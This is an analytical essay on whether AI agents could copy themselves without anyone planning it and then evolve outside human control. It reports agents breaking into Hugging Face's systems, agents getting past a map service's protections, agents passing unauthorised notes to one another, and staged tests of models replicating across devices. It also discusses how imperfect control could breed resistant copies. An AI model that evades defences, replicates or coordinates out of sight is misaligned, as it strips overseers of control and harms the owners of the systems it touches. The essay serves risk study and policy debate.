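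Hugging Face had no access to those logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know whose agents they were. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That is a natural response for anyone who assumes that an attack has an attacker, just as antivirus analysts assumed that a virus had an author. If the agents had been running on a stolen or rented machine, and nobody had come forward five days later, the case might still be recorded as a crime by unknown people.

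Outsiders also found a group of agents running on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes how volunteers noticed the agents trying to get past a map service's protections to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from evaluations of other companies' models. The volunteers found no sign that the agents coordinated in real time, and nothing suggests that any agent copied itself. The volunteers think there are probably more undiscovered fleets.

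They may well be right, because every case here came to light after agents disturbed somebody else's systems or, with the personas, after users posted in public. Lopez described the persona wave in September 2025, about five months after it began. An agent that quietly started a second copy of itself inside one company would have disturbed nobody outside it and had a good chance of going unrecorded.

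### Whether a self-sustaining replicator exists

Anthropic's post of 12 October 2026, which announced Zhou and Freeman's study, treats a fully autonomous AI replicator as a future development. Gupta's Reuters report, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (2026), notes that even the models that completed the whole sequence did so only in simplified tests. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) adds that one test ran a small Google model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, and that models replicated across a simplified test network. It also quotes a prediction, which Anthropic says goes beyond its experiments, of "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control.

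Outside experts disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much this mattered. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis, and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in the same article that nobody yet knew how likely such a spread was, though it was neither impossible nor guaranteed. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois found the results unsurprising, but noted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that nobody had independently verified them. He considered people using AI for hacking the bigger threat at present.

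As Martin's remark implies, Anthropic has a commercial interest in being seen as the careful company. But a company inclined to exaggerate would have had no reason to play down a replicator that was already loose. Anthropic's statement is therefore reasonable evidence that it knew of none, though weaker evidence that none existed.

### How little two years can rule out

In none of these cases did AI agents replicate without anyone planning it. If no such event has been recorded since late 2024, when Meinke and colleagues published their staged tests of models copying their weights, the record covers two years. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper limit of 3/2, or 1.5 recorded events a year, which is 20 times the limit for malware. If analysts recognise only one event in four, the limit on actual events rises to six a year.

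Even two years is too long a period to count. In Air and colleagues' test, the Claude models seldom succeeded before Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Agents that could hardly have copied themselves were unlikely to do so by accident, so the years they were in use should count for little. If we count only the eight months since February, the limit is 4.5 recorded events a year.

Calendar years are also a poor measure because the number of agents keeps growing. A better unit is the agent-year, meaning one agent running for a year or 365 agents running for a day. If OpenAI's July experiments launched 20,000 agents that ran for three days each, they amounted to 164 agent-years in less than a week. Suppose the number of agents grows by a factor *g* each year. If exposure in the first year is 1 unit, it is *g* in the second and *g*² in the third. Two years without an event limit the rate to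 3/(1 + *g*) per unit, so the limit on events expected in the third year is

3*g*²/(1 + *g*).

With no growth (*g* = 1) this gives 1.5 again. If the number of agents doubles each year, the limit is four events in the third year, and if it grows tenfold each year, the limit is 27. Nobody has published a reliable count of running agents, so we don't know *g*, but it is surely above 1.

Growth in the number of agents also makes slow discovery a bigger problem. It took OpenAI 69 days to connect its agents' activity with the break-in. If an unplanned replicator took about as long to discover, we could not yet learn anything from the last 69 days of the record. Those days would account for 9% of two years' exposure if the number of agents were constant, but 36% if it grew tenfold a year, because so many of the agents would have started recently.

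A year spent answering customers' questions offers an agent few occasions to copy itself, while a few days on an impossible task with access to other machines may offer many. In the OpenAI incident, participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning the agents could do, and nearly all the discussion concerned unsolved tasks. Adding up agent-years across all agents would therefore make the lack of recorded cases of unplanned replication look more reassuring than it is for the agents most likely to replicate.

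A record like this can end quickly. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. If that is right, there were no known attacks of this kind at the start of July, although agents in OpenAI's training runs had begun leaving one another notes in May.

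## The dispute over evolution outside human control

No AI agents are known to have produced descendants without human help, so nobody has seen how natural selection would change them over generations. Researchers disagree about whether selection is already shaping AI systems and whether self-copying agents would evolve to escape control.

### Selection by the market

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection has begun. He uses the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into new versions. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents outperform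 those of their rivals, and he thinks these agents will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

He calls such traits selfish, but an AI can have them without a selfish motive. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces people's control somewhat.

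Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They point out that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds became meek because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if they don't. In their view, selfishness typically comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in a broad sense in his premise and in the narrow, blind sense in his conclusion.

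The objection shows that competition alone does not lead to selfish AI, but Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated systems are safe. Breeders produced the American Bully XL, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Computer viruses do not fit well into either the domesticated or the feral category. They reproduce without supervision, as feral animals do, but people write every important new version.

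Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines competed on safety, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Competition can have this effect only if people know whose product failed. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in until OpenAI identified them.

When a company copies its own model, the copying is planned, so market selection affects unplanned replication mainly through *w*. Training can reward habits that nobody asked for, as when OpenAI's training rewarded unauthorised messages between agents. Hendrycks fears this kind of outcome, in which people run the selection and get a result they did not want. OpenAI began training its models against such behaviour, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but only after the attack.

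### Many selectors

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI is closer to the ecosystem scenario than Boudry and Friederich do.

One reason is that anybody can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors write that users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, while platforms may prefer versions that hold people's attention and attackers may prefer ones that do damage. They think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry.

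Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and they bred dogs for many different traits. He thinks this kind of variety makes it less likely that AIs will all become selfish.

He is probably right about AIs in general, but unplanned replication requires only one lineage that spreads. Suppose 1,000 people each modify a model, and each modification has a one in 1,000 chance of producing an agent that copies itself unasked and spreads. If the modifications are independent, the chance of at least one such agent is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). The more varied the modifications are, the closer they come to being independent.

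The persona seeds of 2025 fall between the two scenarios. People made every copy, but Boudry and Friederich themselves write that ideas evolve more or less blindly when people copy them without much reflection. If many users pasted the seeds unreflectively, nobody was really breeding them.

The two sides also disagree about what people can control. Müller and his co-authors argue that farmers selected animals for traits that do not affect control, such as colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI for the cognitive ability that has kept humans in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs now far outplay people and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run commands on a computer.

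Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, if an agent never copies itself in 10,000 independent tests, the true rate could still be three in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 attempts a day across ten million daily runs. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that the inner workings of AI may stay opaque, but says that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. However, breeders had time to correct mistakes because animals reproduce slowly.

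Müller and colleagues also say that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting, citing laboratory work by Pan and colleagues, and have copied themselves by breaking into other machines, citing Air and colleagues' test. Like the other staged tests, these are better evidence of agents' ability to copy themselves than of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

Boudry doubts that AI systems want anything. In biology, he writes, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but a deployed language model gains no such benefit. This does little to lower the chance that replication starts spontaneously, since an agent could copy itself to finish a task without caring whether it survives. His argument is more relevant to how the copies' descendants would behave. He expects drives such as self-preservation to appear only after a very long period of selection in the wild.

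### What forty years of malware support

Boudry predicts a lasting arms race with feral AIs, based on how defenders have dealt with computer viruses. A new virus has a temporary advantage, he argues, but defenders update their protection long before it has infected every computer. He thinks feral AIs would threaten human existence only if one improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

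Defenders and ordinary limits have kept designed malware in check, though defenders did not always catch up in time. The Slammer worm stopped growing because it ran out of vulnerable machines. There were few of these because the worm relied on one weakness in one kind of software. An agent that could look for a different weakness on each machine would have more targets.

Forty years without a catastrophe is also a short record for judging the risk of such a rare event. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.075 a year, and at that rate the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years would be 53%. There are good reasons to think the true chance is much lower, but they are based on how malware works rather than on the length of the record.

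Boudry's evidence does not show that unplanned replicators are rare, and he does not claim that it does. Every virus in the arms race he describes had an author, and an accidental replicator that died out inside one company would not have affected that arms race.

The malware record also doesn't show whether defenders could contain a replicator that adapts by itself. Programmers wrote any new behaviour that malware acquired, so defenders were competing with people who also needed time to develop and test their work. Boudry expects docile AIs to help hunt down feral ones. That may work, but it depends on how capable each kind is, and the malware record includes neither kind.

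### Why antivirus software did not breed resistant viruses

Müller and his co-authors argue that attempts to control an evolving AI would make it harder to control. In a passage that Boudry quotes and accepts, they compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. They expect control of an evolving AI to select for resistance in the same way unless the control is "100% efficient".

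Antivirus software has controlled computer viruses imperfectly since the late 1980s. Malware has become better at evading it, but as far as anyone has shown, programmers made the improvements. If the antibiotic comparison held for ordinary computer viruses, some should have become resistant without programmers' help.

A shortage of variants is one explanation. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one error per ten billion letters when cells with a nucleus copy their DNA. At the memory error rate from ICANN's talk, a program that takes a minute to copy itself picks up about one error per 60 trillion bits. DNA copying may therefore be up to 6,000 times as error-prone.

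Brittleness makes the shortage worse, as the Conficker example shows. If the worm's code was a million bits long, a scanner's 20-byte signature would cover 160 of them, and about eight of the 53,000 bit flips estimated for six years would have hit it. If 0.5% of changes are harmless, the expected number of working variants that escaped this signature is 0.04. Even with Sperl's 11.5%, it is about one, and products with other signatures would still have caught that variant.

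Macro viruses had many working variants, and some escaped scanners that identified each variant exactly. But antivirus makers could update their scanners within hours to detect a new variant, whereas a doctor cannot change an antibiotic's chemistry when it stops working. A macro virus that escaped detection probably lost its advantage before another accidental change could improve it.

Agents may produce variants much more easily than malware does, because an agent can write down how it got past a defence. Copies that inherited the notes would be harder to stop, although this would not be blind selection.

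However, control does not have to be perfect to prevent resistance. If it keeps *R* below 1, every susceptible line dies out, and resistance has to appear before then. Let *u* be the share of new copies that happen to be resistant, and *q* the chance that a line never produces one. Each new copy must be susceptible, with probability 1 − *u*, and its own line must never produce a resistant copy either. With even copying, this gives

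*q* = e^(−*R*(1 − (1 − *u*)*q*)).

The table shows 1 − *q*, the chance that a line starting from one susceptible copy ever produces a resistant one. It assumes that *R* would be 3 without any defence.

| Reduction in *R* from defences | *R* | Resistance if *u* is 1 in 1,000 | Resistance if *u* is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.15% | 11% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.9% | 26% |
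| 60% | 1.2 | 32% | 46% |

If resistant copies are rare, imperfect control works well until *R* passes 1, and then fails abruptly. In IBM's data, *R* for viruses inside well-run organisations was roughly 0.4, so resistance would seldom have had time to appear. If one copy in ten is resistant, as might happen with agents that rewrite themselves, even strong control fails fairly often.

The number of starting copies also matters. At an *R* of 0.6 and a *u* of one in 1,000, a single line has a 0.15% chance of producing resistance, but with 1,000 separate lines there is a 78% chance that at least one will. A widely used model that sometimes copies itself could start that many lines in a week. The resistance argument is therefore weak for ordinary viruses but could be strong for agents, depending on *u*, which nobody has measured.

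### Would parasites be inevitable?

In *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) argue that no evolving population of replicators can stay free of parasites. They imagine a molecule that carries instructions for building a copying machine and a tag that the machine recognises. A copying error may delete some of the instructions but leave the tag. Other molecules' machines will still copy the damaged molecule, which outcompetes the intact ones because it is shorter and so is copied faster.

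A replicator could prevent this if its machine checked the whole sequence before copying it. But checking uses energy and has no benefit when there are no parasites. Variants that check less will therefore take over, and parasites can then arise. The researchers based the shortening step on test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, in which RNA molecules shrank over successive rounds of copying.

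This argument applies only once replicators exist. Koonin and colleagues assume a replicator that copies itself accurately enough to last, and they call explaining how such copying began a daunting task. In their account, parasites arise when replicators break, and an ordinary program has no self-copying ancestor that could break. The lack of spontaneous computer viruses is therefore not evidence against their argument, and their argument gives no reason to think replicators are more likely to arise spontaneously among agents.

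The argument would become relevant if self-copying agents existed. A parasite might then be a set of notes that agents keep passing on although it no longer helps them, or a copy that relies on other agents' accounts. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a simulation in which replicators lose part of their program and become parasites. Because these parasites still resemble the replicators, they may get past defences against strangers. Family resemblance helped defenders against malware, but it could help parasites among agents that trust their own copies.

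Exact copying might keep parasites out. In the reviews published with *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, one reviewer objects that a system can copy as accurately as it likes if it uses enough energy. Koonin and colleagues answer that scarce resources limit how much it will use. Their answer is weaker for computers than for cells. At room temperature, the physical minimum for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, or about three billionths of a joule for a 122-gigabyte model. Real computers use far more, but checking a file's hash still takes little energy compared with sending the file. Agents could probably stay free of damaged copies for a long time if they copied only exact weights, but not if they rewrote their notes.

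Boudry is reassured that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. In Koonin and colleagues' analysis, this depends on the hosts being spread out or divided into compartments. If everything mixes freely, the parasites drive the hosts to extinction and disappear with them. Agents that share one network or file store would be close to mixing freely. But the hosts would be other agents, not people, so parasites might even limit the size of a feral population.

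### Evidence that would change minds

Better records could settle part of the dispute. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system of agents for five properties: the agents can start new instances without a person; their prompts, memories or code persist; something modifies these; some modifications do better than others; and the agents can act on the outside world.

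Rana and Singh published their letter six days before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. The OpenAI agents had four of the five properties to some degree. They left notes that later agents used, changed their conventions, adopted some of these and ignored others, and reached the internet. They are not known to have started new agents.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records, which would show where each version's prompts, memories and tools came from. Antivirus researchers had to guess a virus's ancestry from its code. Lineage records would show an investigator which changes a copy had inherited, so *d* would rise.

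Such records would be strong evidence against Boudry's view if they showed a line of agents that nobody had launched, in which inherited changes let later copies escape a defence that had caught earlier ones. One escaped agent would not be enough, since he already expects that.

Müller and his co-authors should worry less if agents with all five properties ran for a long time, unrequested copies stayed rare or died out, and later copies did not become harder to catch. To show with 95% confidence that unrequested copying occurs in fewer than one in a million runs, researchers would need three million independent runs without a case, and many more if all the runs used one model.

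If Hendrycks is right, traits that weaken human control should become more common in the models that win customers. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the opposite has happened, with models scoring better on alignment tests as companies compete. These scores would be more convincing if the tests matched the conditions in which agents work, because OpenAI found that the same model can behave very differently under different instructions and software.

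Both sides support the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who apply the principle often ignore the benefits they give up. A ban could reduce the number of designed replicators, and with it the number of accidental variants, but it would not stop an agent from copying itself when nobody had decided to release a replicator.
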